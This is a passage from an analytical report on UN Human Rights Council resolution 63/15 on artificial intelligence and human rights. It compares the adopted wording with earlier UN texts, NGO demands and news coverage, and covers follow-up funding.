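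Bangladesh has said little in public about why it chose this subject. According to a press release from its mission, reported by bdnews24.com, the mission presented the initiative in August under the direction of the foreign ministry in Dhaka, so it was government policy, not just a project of the diplomats in Geneva. The mission described the aim as a "balanced, forward-looking and human rights-centred" approach that recognises what AI can do for development and innovation while taking account of its effects on rights. This description is close to the August speech, and it explains the kind of text Bangladesh wanted better than its reasons for leading.

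### Bangladesh's own record

Bangladesh's laws on online speech had brought it into conflict with the UN office it was now asking for a report on AI. The Digital Security Act of 2018 allowed the police to arrest people without a warrant for some kinds of online expression. In March 2023 Türk called on the government to suspend the act immediately, saying the authorities were using it to arrest and intimidate journalists and human rights defenders. Parliament replaced it that September with the Cyber Security Act, which Amnesty International criticised for keeping most of the old offences.

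The government responsible for both laws fell in August 2024. In May 2025, the interim government replaced the 2023 act with an ordinance that dropped several of the speech offences. The two older laws are therefore poor evidence of what Bangladesh intended in 2026. They are more relevant to its proposal to apply existing human rights law to AI, because that law had not kept Bangladesh from passing either act. The country had been bound by the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights since 2000.

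## What does the adopted text say?

Resolution 63/15 has a long preamble and 23 numbered operative paragraphs. The Council affirms that international law applies to AI and calls on states to take human rights into account when they regulate it, but largely leaves them to choose the measures. The Swiss news agency ATS probably overstated the text twice, in saying that it bans every application that does not honour human rights and that it requires human control of every decision in which AI plays a part.

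*Towards a global AI human rights law?*, a blog post by Professor Yuval Shany for the Institute for Ethics in AI, summarises the resolution in order and quotes from the preamble. Shany counts 13 co-sponsors from four UN regions, but he links to a document in the series used for tabled drafts, so his count may leave out states that signed on later and his summary may miss any oral revision. The ATS report carried by La Télé paraphrases the operative paragraphs without giving their numbers or exact verbs, so it shows what they cover more reliably than how strongly they are worded.

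### How much the verbs ask

The opening verb of an operative paragraph is usually the best sign of how strongly the Council is asking for action. When the Council "reaffirms" or "recognizes" something, it states a position and asks nobody to act. "Invites" and "encourages" are soft requests, common in paragraphs about companies and other bodies that the Council cannot instruct. "Calls upon" is more direct, and "urges" is slightly stronger.

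The words after the verb can matter as much as the verb itself. A state can "consider" an effect and then do nothing about it. A call for "appropriate measures" is a request for action, but each government decides what is appropriate.

### The preamble

The preamble begins with the texts and bodies the Council is building on. Shany lists the two main human rights covenants, the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, the Global Digital Compact, earlier Council resolutions, and a recommendation on the ethics of AI that the members of UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, adopted in 2021. Much of this list is conventional. The UN General Assembly's 2023 resolution 78/213, *Promotion and protection of human rights in the context of digital technologies*, already cites the UNESCO recommendation and the Guiding Principles. The newest references are to the preliminary report of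 the UN's scientific panel on AI and to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both from 2026.

One of the covenants covers economic, social and cultural rights, such as health, education, work and social security. A public office might well use AI to make decisions about individuals in these areas. In *HRC63* (2026), a statement the International Service for Human Rights published as the session closed, NGOs welcomed the resolution's attention to AI's effects on these rights.

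In the middle of the preamble, the Council describes how AI can help or harm human rights. The benefits include better health care, education and research. The rights at risk include privacy, freedom of expression, equal treatment, participation in public affairs and decent working conditions. The Council also mentions children, victims of racism, and "low-resource" languages, which have too little digital text to train AI systems well.

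Some of this goes beyond what the Council agreed in 2023. In resolution 53/29, it observed that digital divides "may reflect and amplify existing social, cultural and economic inequalities". In the new text, according to ISHR, the Council also acknowledges that AI development and the wealth it creates are highly concentrated. It also recognises that AI can harm people's enjoyment of a clean, healthy and sustainable environment.

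The last part of the preamble comes closest to a set of principles. It states that "human dignity and human agency should remain central" from design to governance. It also supports promoting transparency, explainability and accountability, along with "appropriate safeguards, meaningful human oversight and access to effective remedies". These are probably the protections that matter most to people subject to AI decisions, but in the preamble they are principles rather than requests. Governments and courts can use them to interpret the operative paragraphs.

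Many of these phrases resemble wording in earlier texts, and the table compares some examples. A match shows that an earlier text contained the idea, but not that the core group copied it from that text.

| Resolution 63/15 | Earlier text | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "appropriate safeguards, meaningful human oversight" | Resolution 47/23 (2021): "appropriate safeguards and human oversight" | "Meaningful" is new, and the subject is AI alone |
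| "design, development, deployment, use and governance" | Resolution 47/23 (2021): "conception, design, use, development, further deployment" | "Governance" is new |
| Transparency, explainability, accountability and remedies | Resolution 53/29 (2023), paragraph 3 | The 2023 text had them in an operative paragraph, with the weak verb "pay particular attention" |
| Digital divides within and between countries | Resolution 53/29 (2023), preamble | The new text adds the concentration of AI development and wealth |
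| A clean, healthy and sustainable environment | Council resolution 48/13 (2021), which recognised this as a human right | The Council applies the phrase to AI |

The addition of "meaningful" is small but useful. The UN Human Rights Council (2021) had referred only to "human oversight", which a government could claim to provide by having an official sign off on whatever a computer recommends. Such a sign-off is harder to defend as meaningful oversight.

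### International law throughout the AI life cycle

According to Shany, the Council opens the operative part by reaffirming that AI can both help and harm human rights, and that international law applies to its design, development, deployment, use and governance. This adds no new duty, but it makes it harder for a government to argue that treaties older than the technology do not cover it.

ATS reported this as a demand that every stage of AI comply with international law. The difference is slight for states, which have to comply with the law that binds them anyway, but larger for companies. Human rights treaties bind the states that ratify them, not software companies, so a developer that trains a model on private medical records does not itself breach the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The state has to protect people from the developer, normally through its own laws.

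The five stages in the preamble cover most of the AI life cycle, but the list in General Assembly resolution 78/265 of March 2024 is more specific and also includes testing, sale, procurement and decommissioning. A government could argue that buying a system is part of "deployment" or "use", but naming "procurement" would have left less room for argument.

Shany thinks the applicable law may include international humanitarian law, the rules that govern armed conflict. If so, the paragraph covers military AI, which the Assembly expressly excluded from resolution 78/265. But the Council would only be confirming that those rules apply to AI, not setting limits on its use in weapons.

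### Regulation and discrimination

The Council then calls upon states to consider AI's implications for human rights when they develop their own regulatory frameworks, and to take appropriate measures against its negative effects. "Calls upon" is a fairly firm verb, but the requests themselves are much looser. A state could comply by discussing human rights while drafting an AI law, and the wording sets no deadline and does not oblige it to pass a law.

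ATS names discrimination as one of the effects that states must fight. The more concrete wording on training data and bias audits in resolution 53/29 still stands, so a government or NGO can use it to help define the vaguer phrase "appropriate measures".

The Council also wants rules on AI to take account of different national contexts and capacities, and to ensure access to information about AI systems. The wording on national contexts lets a poor country that cannot afford a specialised regulator start with simpler rules, but a government that doesn't want to regulate can also use it as an excuse. Access to information is useful in both cases, because outsiders cannot challenge a system they do not know about.

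### Did the Council call for a ban?

ATS and Shany both describe the regulation paragraph, so ATS's wording can be checked against Shany's. ATS writes that states "must" fight discrimination and other effects of AI, while Shany describes a call upon states to take appropriate measures. ATS seems to have turned a request into an obligation, as short news reports often do. It may have done the same when it wrote that any application that fails to honour human rights "must" be banned.

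The order of the text is also evidence that it contains no ban. ATS places the ban between the demand for compliance with international law and the request about regulation. Shany goes directly from the applicability of international law to regulation, and a legal scholar would be unlikely to omit a general ban at that point.

ATS may have been paraphrasing the narrower wording in General Assembly resolution 78/265, which Article 19 and other NGOs quoted in their joint statement. In that resolution, the Assembly called on states to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that are impossible to operate in line with human rights law or that pose undue risks. If the Council reused those words, it went further than it had in 2023.

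Even so, the Assembly's formula would fall short of what ATS reported. A request to stop using a system is weaker than a law that forbids others to sell or use it. The condition is also much narrower, because it covers only systems that are impossible to operate lawfully. A hiring system that rejects too many women does not honour human rights today, but its owner can argue that better data and regular audits would fix it. Under a rule against every application that fails to honour human rights, the owner would have to withdraw it anyway.

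### Human oversight and accountability

ATS also makes the strong claim that the resolution requires a human to control any decision in which AI plays a part. Taken literally, this would require a person to check every email a spam filter blocks and every card payment a bank's fraud detection stops. The Council's 47 member governments are unlikely to have accepted so broad a requirement without a vote.

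Shany quotes the phrase "meaningful human oversight" from the preamble, which is a looser standard than human control of each decision. An official could approve every result before it takes effect, watch the system as it runs and step in when something looks wrong, or review a sample of decisions each month and change the settings. All three are forms of oversight, but only the first gives a human the final say in every case. The quoted phrase does not specify which form a state should choose or which decisions are serious enough to need the strictest one.

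ATS lists human control among the demands on states, so the resolution probably also addresses it in an operative paragraph. That would make human control a request to states as well as a principle, though the request might not cover every decision.

ATS has one short sentence on accountability, which says that responsibilities must be established. This probably means that people should be able to find out whether the agency that used a system, the company that supplied it, or both are responsible for a harmful decision. The sentence does not set a rule on liability, which would settle who has to pay compensation and what the injured person has to prove.

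### Companies

In the preamble, the Council supports human rights due diligence and impact assessments as ways for states and businesses to find and deal with the harm AI does. In the Guiding Principles, due diligence is a continuing process in which a company looks for the harm its products or business relationships may cause, acts on what it finds, checks whether its response worked and reports on it. An impact assessment is usually one part of this, such as a study done before a product goes on sale to find out whom it might harm.

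None of this legally binds companies. According to Shany, the operative part includes the principles on business and human rights among the rules that may apply to AI. A state can make due diligence binding by writing it into national law, but the Council leaves that step to governments, some of which have no such legislation.

The responsibility also applies to businesses that use AI built by others. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights (2025), a group of independent experts, devoted a report to states and businesses that buy and use AI without developing it. A bank that licenses a credit-scoring model, for example, cannot leave the responsibility entirely to the vendor, because the bank chose the model and decides how to use the scores.

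### Developing countries and digital public goods

The Council wants developing countries to have "full, equal and meaningful participation" in discussions of AI. To that end, it calls for capacity development, knowledge-sharing, technology transfer and access to open models in the preamble. According to ATS, it later demands that all countries be able to take part in discussions on regulating AI, and requests stronger international cooperation and more coherence between initiatives.

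Participation is probably the easiest of these to deliver, because governments control who sits in their meetings. Technology transfer is harder because private companies own much of the most advanced AI, so governments usually can't give it away. Open models, which anyone can download and adapt, avoid part of that problem, but running a large one still takes expensive computers. This limits how far open models alone can spread technical capacity, which Velez said the Council does not want concentrated among a few actors.

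According to ATS, the Council also wants states, the UN and others to promote digital public goods, notably through access to digital infrastructure. ATS uses "should" for this, which is weaker than the "must" it uses elsewhere. The Global Digital Compact uses "digital public goods" for open-source software, open data, open AI models and similar resources that respect privacy and do no harm. It separately covers digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems such as those for digital identity or payments. The resolution's reference to infrastructure has practical value because a free AI model published by a ministry would not help people without an internet connection.

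### A refused benefit

Suppose a welfare office buys an AI system to screen applications for a disability benefit. An eligible woman applies, but the system marks her ineligible. A caseworker confirms the result, and the office sends her a refusal.

The resolution starts from the premise that existing law covers the woman's case. The covenant on economic, social and cultural rights includes a right to social security, and a state that has ratified it keeps its duties when it hands part of the work to software. The same would be true if she had applied through a website. The UN Human Rights Council (2023) noted in resolution 54/21, on privacy, that automated decisions made online can affect people's rights offline.

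Before buying the system, the office should have assessed how it might affect claimants. Suppose it finds that the system wrongly refuses 2% of eligible applicants who apply in the majority language and 6% of those who apply in a minority language. With 10,000 eligible applicants in the first group and 500 in the second, the system makes 230 wrong refusals, an overall error rate of about 2.2%. This is close to the majority-language rate and obscures the minority-language rate, which is three times as high. The Council's concern with discrimination and low-resource languages is a reason for the state to examine the two groups separately, and its call for appropriate measures is a reason to act on the difference. The text does not set an acceptable error rate, so the state could retrain the system, send all minority-language applications to a caseworker, or stop using it.

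The caseworker provides the human oversight. If they confirm 240 refusals in an eight-hour day, they spend two minutes on each, which is hardly enough to read a medical file. The office could still say that a human had checked every decision, and ATS's version of the rule would allow that claim. A critic could reply that this fails the preamble's standard of *meaningful* oversight, because the caseworker has no real chance to reject the machine's output.

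The supplier should have done its own due diligence, including testing for this kind of error and telling the office what it found. The resolution gives the office no power to force the supplier to explain how the system works. For that, the office needs a contractual right to test and audit the system, or a national law that requires disclosure. The Guiding Principles advise states to oversee the companies they hire for services that may affect human rights, so a contract without such terms would be the state's failure as well as the supplier's.

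To challenge the refusal properly, the woman needs to know that AI played a part in it and why it went against her. The preamble supports this by referring to transparency, explainability and effective remedies. But the resolution does not create a new appeal body or give her a claim she can take to court. She has to use whatever appeal her country's law provides. Her lawyer could cite the resolution in that appeal as non-binding evidence of how governments understand their existing duties.

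If she wins, the office has to correct the decision in her case, but it may not have to stop using the system. A ban like the one ATS reported would require it to stop if the system discriminates, while the Assembly's 2024 formula would let it keep the system if it could show that better data and more careful checks would make the system lawful.

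## Which disputed points were settled, weakened or left out?

The sponsors got much of what they had asked for in August on cooperation and access for developing countries. The adopted text also covers the environment and the concentration of wealth, which they had not mentioned then. Proposals to limit AI were less successful. There is no good evidence that the Council took up High Commissioner Volker Türk's call for "red lines", and NGOs thought the text included too little about surveillance and freedom of assembly.

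No draft from the consultations is public, so outsiders cannot tell which phrases a state proposed, softened or struck out. They can only compare the final text with public demands and earlier UN wording, such as the sponsors' speeches of 24 August, Türk's speech of 7 September, the Council's 2023 resolution on digital technologies, and a report that OHCHR published in June. If an idea appears in one of these but not in the resolution, a delegation may have proposed it and lost, or nobody may have raised it.

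### What NGOs welcomed and regretted

A group of NGOs assessed the whole session in a joint statement that ISHR published on 7 October, the day after the Council adopted the resolution. In the paragraph on AI, they welcomed the Council's recognition that AI affects economic, social and cultural rights and can harm people's enjoyment of a healthy environment. They also noted that the Council had acknowledged that adoption of AI has been uneven "within and among countries and populations", and that a small part of the world controls most of its development and the resulting wealth.

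Their criticisms varied in strength. They asked the core group to go further on the environment in future, and said the Council could have used stronger language about how AI amplifies the risks and harms that historically marginalised groups face. They used the word "regret" only about the effects of AI on freedom of assembly and association and the harm done by AI-enabled surveillance, neither of which they thought the text dealt with "sufficiently". They added that AI designed and used for surveillance and control is already a threat.

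"Not sufficiently" could mean that the resolution covers a point in one vague phrase or not at all. The NGOs' statement is good evidence of what they found missing, but it does not show how those gaps arose, and the NGOs did not accuse any state of blocking stronger wording.

Velez's assessment of the session for the International Commission of Jurists was more positive. He called the adoption "particularly noteworthy" and counted the Council's work on new technologies as a concrete contribution to human rights. He stressed the concentration of technical capacity, the issue on which the sponsors had achieved the most.

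The sponsors had promised a balanced text that the whole Council could accept, and Bangladesh's mission used the word "balanced" again after the adoption, according to bdnews24.com. There is a human rights argument for balance. If software helps a rural clinic detect tuberculosis on an X-ray, it serves the patients' right to health, and a resolution that contained only warnings would miss that. In a statement issued in Bern on 7 October, reproduced in *The impact of AI on human rights* (Ziegler, 2026), Switzerland said the session had examined both the risks of AI and the opportunities it offers for protecting human rights. It singled out transitional justice, the work of dealing with mass abuses after a war or dictatorship, as an area where AI could make a major difference. For example, investigators could use it to search archives too large for people to read.

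"Balance" can mean that a resolution covers both the benefits and harms of AI, which few NGOs would oppose. It can also mean that governments may weigh the benefits against the harms, which human rights law limits much more strictly. If AI helps a welfare office pay 99 claimants faster but refuses the hundredth because of her ethnicity, the office is still accountable to her. The adopted text seems closer to the first meaning, because the Council starts from the position that existing international law applies to AI.

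### Red lines and independent verification

Türk's two proposals of 7 September, common red lines and independent safety checks, depend on each other. He has explained the thinking behind them by comparing AI with medicine. According to a United Nations transcript, he told a meeting on AI that a new drug goes through clinical trials, regulatory review and market authorisation, which can take 10 to 15 years, and that many fail. He then asked whether the world was taking the same care with AI.

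In terms of drug regulation, a red line is the rule that keeps a dangerous product off the market, and independent verification is the regulator's testing. Without that testing, governments would have to take the developer's word that a system stays within the limits. The comparison is imperfect because an approved drug remains the same molecule, while developers update AI models often and customers put one model to thousands of uses. A single approval would soon be out of date, so verification would have to be continuous.

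OHCHR, the office Türk heads, had made a narrower proposal in June. Its report was almost certainly the study the Council had requested in resolution 59/11, because its title names the subject of the older series, it builds on the earlier mapping report and it sets out what states must do throughout the AI life cycle. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2026), OHCHR advised states to apply the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty about a serious danger is a reason for caution. OHCHR said states should not use AI, or should prohibit its use, in high-risk settings where they cannot effectively reduce the risks. Its examples of such settings were law enforcement, border management, welfare administration and military applications.

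The differences matter in practice. Take a border agency that wants to use software to judge from travellers' faces whether they are lying.

- If the practice were on an agreed list of red lines, the agency could not use the software, however accurate the supplier said it was.
- Under OHCHR's advice, it could not use the software unless it could bring the risks under control.
- Under the General Assembly's 2024 wording, which Article 19 and other NGOs have promoted, it should stop if it could not run the system in line with human rights law or if the risks were undue.
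- Under the Council's call for "appropriate measures", it might decide that a training course for border guards was enough.

Accounts of the 2026 resolution clearly support only the last of these, because the news agency ATS probably overstated the outcome when it reported a general ban in the story carried by La Télé.

Neither that story nor Professor Yuval Shany's summary of the text mentions independent verification. The Council does support "meaningful human oversight", but a caseworker who reviews a computer's decisions can provide that while working for the office that bought the system. An independent verifier works for neither the user nor the supplier and can report that both are wrong. Bangladesh's promise to avoid parallel mechanisms still allowed the Council to ask states to set up their own inspectors. In June, OHCHR had recommended that oversight bodies have the powers and money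 to monitor violations.

Türk spoke more than a week before the first round of consultations, so delegations had time to turn his ideas into a paragraph, but no public record shows that any did. The core group was familiar with the idea of prohibiting some uses, since Austria and Greece apply the European Union's AI Act, which since February 2025 has banned practices such as building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately copying photographs from the internet. The Council's 47 members would have found it much harder to agree on a list of prohibited uses, because each item could have given some government a reason to call a vote. Türk's proposals therefore look more like a separate agenda that the resolution did not adopt than a part of the draft that was dropped.

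### Surveillance and freedom of assembly

Surveillance was on the Council's agenda well before the September talks. On 17 June it debated a report by Irene Khan, then its independent expert on freedom of expression. According to the Geneva International Centre for Justice (GICJ, 2026), an NGO that follows the Council, Khan warned about the rapid expansion of AI and digital surveillance and the growing concentration of power. The next day, OHCHR published its own report and warned that AI makes mass surveillance possible, with "chilling effects on collective rights", in the words of the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's summary.

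A chilling effect is the harm done when people give up a right because they fear the consequences of using it. Suppose police put face-recognition cameras along the route of a march, and a nurse stays at home because she works for a public hospital and thinks her employer might find out. The cameras never record her face, so she has little claim under the right to privacy, but she has still lost the chance to protest. Freedom of association faces a similar problem, because software that maps who calls whom can reveal the members of a new trade union before the union goes public.

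This is why the NGOs treated assembly and association as separate subjects. The preamble to the 2026 resolution names privacy, freedom of expression and participation in public affairs among the rights at risk. A lawyer could use all three against the cameras, but none fully covers what the nurse lost.

In 2023, the Council listed facial recognition, tracking and profiling among the uses of AI that could seriously endanger rights without safeguards, though it did not ban them. If the new text has no similar list, it is weaker on this point than the 2023 text. That would not prove that a state removed anything in September, because neither Bangladesh nor Egypt mentioned surveillance when they announced the draft.

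Campaigners can still rely on other texts, including the 2023 resolution and the Council's resolutions on privacy and peaceful protests. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, wrote in its 2020 guidance on assembly that facial recognition can infringe the privacy of people in a crowd even though they are in public. That guidance is more useful to the nurse than anything known to be in the AI resolution. The omission matters more for governments that use the new resolution as a guide to AI and may not consult the other texts.

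### Marginalised groups

On marginalised groups, the NGOs disagreed with the Council mainly about emphasis. The Council wants states to fight discrimination, and in the preamble it mentions children, victims of racism and languages with little digital text. In a 2023 resolution, it had also drawn attention to digital divides based on age, disability, gender and geography, and said that designers should consult people with disabilities about technologies meant to help them. It also recognised then that the risks of digital technologies can fall disproportionately on women and girls.

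The NGOs wanted more about how AI *amplifies* existing harm, which is a stronger claim than that AI can discriminate. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police have recorded 60 offences in one and 40 in the other because they patrolled the first more heavily. Software that predicts crime from these records sends 70% of patrols to the first district. If recorded offences are split the same way as patrols, next year's figures will be 70 and 30. The gap will have doubled, although only the police have changed their behaviour.

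A check on individual decisions could easily miss this, since every offence in the records really happened. OHCHR's June report advised states to make sure their checks can find harms that build up over time or fall on whole groups, especially historically marginalised communities. Similar wording in the resolution would have given the NGOs much of what they asked for, and the Council could have taken it from this report, which it had requested. The general duty to fight discrimination covers the two districts in principle, but it does little to help a government notice that something is wrong.

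### Did gender move to another resolution?

The Council adopted a resolution on women, girls and digital technologies by consensus on the same day as the AI text. According to ATS, the Council told states to protect the rights of women and girls when these technologies are used, and to prevent the gender-based violence that the technologies make easier. Such violence includes stalking someone through her phone or spreading faked sexual images of her. ATS described the resolution as the first of its kind. It was the first under this initiative, but the Council had already dealt with violence against women and girls in digital settings in resolution 38/5 of 2018.

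Armenia led the new text and had set out its aims at the United Nations organizational meeting on 24 August. It wanted states and international bodies to cooperate better against existing and new forms of online discrimination. It also wanted women and girls to participate fully in decisions about how digital technologies are designed, developed, deployed and governed. The AI resolution covers nearly the same stages.

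The AI draft and Armenia's draft were separate initiatives from the day they were announced, so gender was not cut from the AI draft during the talks and handed to Armenia as compensation. The UN Human Rights Council's online schedule lists talks on Armenia's draft on 11, 16 and 18 September, at times that did not clash with the AI rounds. On the 18th, the third round on Armenia's draft began at 10:30, just as the morning round on AI was due to end. Diplomats could attend both and argue that a point on women belonged in the other text, but it is not known whether any did.

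The division also risks leaving some discrimination against women unaddressed. In June, the Council's expert group on discrimination against women and girls had called for regulation of AI that takes account of gender. Mullen (2026), in *A call for gender responsive regulation in a new digital age*, reports that most speakers in the two-day debate said the governance of AI should be accountable, transparent, inclusive and non-discriminatory. These demands cover much more than violence. For example, a recruitment program that gives lower scores to applicants with a career gap may reject many mothers, though no stalking or abuse is involved. Armenia's aims and the AI resolution's concern with discrimination are both broad enough to include such a case. But in ATS's summaries, Armenia's text is mostly about protection from violence, and the AI resolution mentions discrimination only in general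 terms. A government could therefore read each text as leaving the recruitment program to the other.

The Council partly addressed gender elsewhere, by adopting a separate resolution on women, girls and digital technologies. There is no evidence that this was part of a bargain over the AI resolution, or that the two resolutions together do what the experts called for.

### Companies

OHCHR had asked for the most in this area. In June it recommended that states combine regulation with incentives to hold companies to account. It also said that governments buying AI or running a service with a private partner should require, among other things, an independent human rights impact assessment, transparency, continuing checks and contract terms that make the supplier answerable. OHCHR also wanted states to protect people's right to contest decisions made with AI, and to remove legal barriers to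 justice such as excessive claims of trade secrecy.

That last recommendation deals with a common obstacle. For example, a woman challenging a loan refusal needs to know which facts counted against her, but the bank may reply that the scoring formula belongs to its supplier and is confidential.

The Council settled on milder language, which supports human rights due diligence and impact assessments in the preamble and relies on the existing principles on business and human rights, which do not bind companies. The Council also wants people to have access to information about AI systems, which could help the woman if her country turned it into law. The published accounts give no sign that the Council asked states to make assessments independent or to limit trade secrecy.

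The reference to the Guiding Principles was probably the easiest wording to agree on. The Council had endorsed them in 2011, and states did not have to reopen the question of whether companies should have binding duties, which they have been debating in separate treaty talks since 2015. The result is weak compared with OHCHR's advice, but an early draft may never have gone further, since Bangladesh had not mentioned companies at all in August.

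### Military uses

The Council seems to have neither excluded military AI nor set limits on it, though Shany thinks the resolution may cover the laws of war.

OHCHR's advice was more demanding. CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems* lists military use, policing, welfare and migration as areas where the office wants especially careful and continuous checks. As noted above, OHCHR also wanted states to give up or prohibit military uses whose risks they cannot control.

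If the resolution mentions the laws of war, a government could not claim that no rules apply to an AI system that selects targets. But the mention could also weaken protection for civilians. The laws of war let a commander attack a military target even if civilians will probably die, as long as the expected harm to them is not excessive compared with the military advantage. Human rights law is normally much stricter about killing, so a government could accept the mention and then argue that the more permissive rules apply in its case.

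The UN Human Rights Council was already addressing military technology separately. In 2022, Austria, Costa Rica, Ecuador, Panama, Peru and Uruguay proposed the draft that became resolution 51/22, *Human rights implications of new and emerging technologies in the military domain*, in which the Council asked its Advisory Committee for a study. Austria later joined the core group on AI. Because the military study was under way, delegations had a good reason to leave military questions out of Bangladesh's draft, so the lack of detail on them is weak evidence that anyone tried to add some and failed.

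### The environment

The environmental wording is one of the clearer gains. Neither Bangladesh nor Egypt had mentioned the environment in August, but the Council now recognises that AI systems can harm people's enjoyment of a clean, healthy and sustainable environment. The most obvious concerns are the electricity and water that data centres use, and the mining needed to make their equipment. It is not known whether the sponsors included this in their first draft or added it at someone's request.

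Beyond recognising the harm, the Council could, for example, have asked states to make operators publish how much power and water each large data centre uses, so that a town with a water shortage could decide whether to accept one. Nothing in the accounts of the text suggests that it did. The NGOs therefore responded fairly by welcoming the recognition and asking the core group to do more next time. The issue is also difficult for developing countries, because the computing capacity they want would bring some of this harm to their own territory.

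### Who has the technology?

In an August speech, Bangladesh asked for international cooperation, capacity-building and meaningful participation. The resolution includes all three, along with technology transfer and access to open models. The Council also went beyond the speech by acknowledging that AI development and its profits are highly concentrated and, as Velez reports, by insisting that technical capacity should not stay in the hands of a few. On the published evidence, the sponsors did best on these points.

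The resolution's remedy for concentration is mostly wider access to AI. The accounts of the resolution do not mention other measures a state could take, such as breaking up large companies, taxing their profits or making them share data with competitors. Wider access is easier to agree on because the countries and companies that are ahead do not have to give up their position, but it may leave the concentration largely unchanged. A ministry that downloads an open model gets a useful tool, while the company that released it keeps its engineers and data centres, and usually a better model that it has not released.

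This part of the resolution is also in tension with the part the NGOs regretted. The computers and models that help a health ministry read X-rays can also help an interior ministry identify protesters. Khan had warned in June about surveillance and the concentration of power together. If AI spreads to more governments without firm limits on surveillance, a few companies may lose some power while many governments gain power over their citizens. The NGOs' phrase about uneven adoption "within" countries could describe a capital city with excellent AI and a countryside where people have neither AI nor a say in how officials use it.

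The broad wording probably helped the resolution pass. States agreed more easily on who should take part in discussions of AI than on what the UN should do in them. On 25 November, seven weeks later, a General Assembly committee split over a draft affirming the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that 79 states voted for it, 57 voted against and 47 abstained. The United States and the European Union had both objected to the draft. In Geneva, two EU members had been willing to sponsor a call for developing countries to take part in discussions of AI.

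### The points compared

No early draft is public, so the second column of the table gives the closest earlier demand or UN wording. The last column compares the final text with that demand or wording, which may never have been in a draft.

| Point | Earlier demand or wording | Adopted text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions | OHCHR, June 2026: give up or prohibit high-risk uses if the risks cannot be controlled. Türk, September: agree on red lines | "Appropriate measures" against negative effects; ATS also reports a ban, probably an overstatement | Weaker than either demand |
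| Independent verification | Türk, September 2026: set up independent checks on AI safety | Meaningful human oversight, which need not be independent | Apparently left out |
| Surveillance | Council, 2023: facial recognition, tracking and profiling named as possible dangers | Privacy listed among the rights at risk; "not sufficiently" covered, according to the NGOs | Weak; no proposal or refusal on record |
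| Assembly and association | OHCHR, June 2026: mass surveillance discourages the use of collective rights | "Not sufficiently" covered, according to the NGOs | Weak; no proposal or refusal on record |
| Marginalised groups | OHCHR, June 2026: look for harms that build up or fall on whole groups | Discrimination in general; children, victims of racism and low-resource languages mentioned | Included, in weaker terms than the NGOs wanted |
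| Women and girls | Council, 2023: risks can fall disproportionately on them | General wording on discrimination; a separate resolution on digital technologies the same day | Partly covered elsewhere, on a track that was separate from the start |
| Companies | OHCHR, June 2026: require independent assessments in public purchasing and limit trade secrecy | Support for due diligence and impact assessments, with no binding duties | Settled on existing UN principles |
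| Military uses | General Assembly, 2024: excluded. OHCHR, June 2026: covered by its advice on prohibitions | International law applies, possibly including the laws of war | Left open |
| Environmental harm | Not mentioned by the sponsors in August 2026 | Harm to a healthy environment recognised | Included, without known measures to reduce it |
| Concentration and access | Bangladesh, August 2026: cooperation, capacity-building and participation | All three, plus technology transfer, open models and concern about concentration | Settled, and broader than the August announcement |

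## What follow-up was agreed, and can the United Nations pay for it?

The Council asked for a discussion of AI at its June 2027 session and a report from OHCHR roughly a year after the adoption. OHCHR can probably manage both. But its approved budget for 2026 was about 10% smaller than in 2025, and by late August it had received only around 80% of that budget, so the report may well come late and unedited.

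### The discussion and the report

Both dates come from the ATS story carried by La Télé. ATS writes that OHCHR must "notamment" (among other things) deliver a report, so the Council may have given the office other work. The story does not say what format the discussion will take, what the report will cover or whom OHCHR must consult.

The Council's 66th session will be in September 2027, so the June discussion falls in the 65th session and a report due in a year would go to the 66th. Delegations would discuss AI about three months before they could read OHCHR's report, though OHCHR could use what they said.

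The Council has previously planned a panel followed by a report. A group led by China had arranged a panel on inequality and economic and social rights for 9 September, with a report on the discussion due at the 66th session, according to the United Nations transcript of the organizational meeting on 24 August 2026. If the AI report is also mainly an account of a discussion, it will cost fairly little to write but may add little to the legal study that OHCHR published in June 2026. A new study would be more useful but take more work.

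The two requests join a calendar that already included work on digital technologies:

| Time | Event | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Between the 63rd and 64th sessions | Meeting of governments, companies, NGOs and others on digital technologies | Resolution 59/11 |
| 64th session, early 2027 | OHCHR report on that meeting | Resolution 59/11 |
| 65th session, June 2027 | Council discussion on AI | Resolution 63/15 |
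| June 2027 | AI summit in Geneva | Separate from the Council |
| 66th session, from September 2027 | OHCHR report on AI | Resolution 63/15 |

The next digital technologies resolution may also come up in June, so diplomats could be discussing AI under one resolution while negotiating over it in another.

ATS probably mentioned the summit as background for its Swiss readers. The mention comes straight after the resolution's demand that all countries be able to join discussions on regulating AI, and ATS adds that regulation will come up at the summit. But it doesn't attribute that sentence to the resolution, as it does several nearby ones. Nothing in the story suggests that the Council asked for its discussion or OHCHR's report to feed into the summit. The discussion could still benefit from having AI specialists in Geneva that month, but the report would come too late for the summit.

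### Why not a new expert or working group?

The Council created no new body on AI, and no public record shows that anyone asked for one in the 2026 talks. One had been proposed in July 2024, when the Council's co-facilitators on new technologies drafted recommendations for its President, in an outline posted by the Permanent Mission of Luxembourg in Geneva (2024). They suggested that states prepare a resolution to set up a "geographically representative multistakeholder Task Force" to make the work of different actors in the Council more coherent, so it would have coordinated their work rather than inspected AI systems.

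A special rapporteur, an independent expert whom the Council appoints to follow a subject, would have given AI more lasting attention. Rapporteurs visit countries, write to governments about individual cases and report regularly, whereas a request for a single report requires nothing more of OHCHR after delivery.

But a new expert would have joined a system that was already short of money. Deputy High Commissioner Awa Dabo told the August meeting that existing experts were limited to about one country visit a year per mandate. ISHR and other NGOs said in their joint statement at the end of the session that efficiency measures had cut reporting and resources for about one in four thematic mandates.

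New investigations were also slow to start. The Council created an investigative mechanism for Afghanistan in the autumn of 2025, but in late August 2026 its first staff were still not expected for some weeks. The Council set up a commission of inquiry on the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo in February 2025, and the commission made its first mission to the country in July 2026. Dabo blamed hiring restrictions in particular for the commission's difficulties. An AI body that needed its own staff could have spent much of its first year waiting for them.

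Asking the Advisory Committee for a study, as the Council did in 2019, would also have been risky, because OHCHR lacked the money to organise the committee's August 2026 session. A report by OHCHR's existing staff was therefore probably the safest request the sponsors could make, though not the most ambitious.

### The cost estimate

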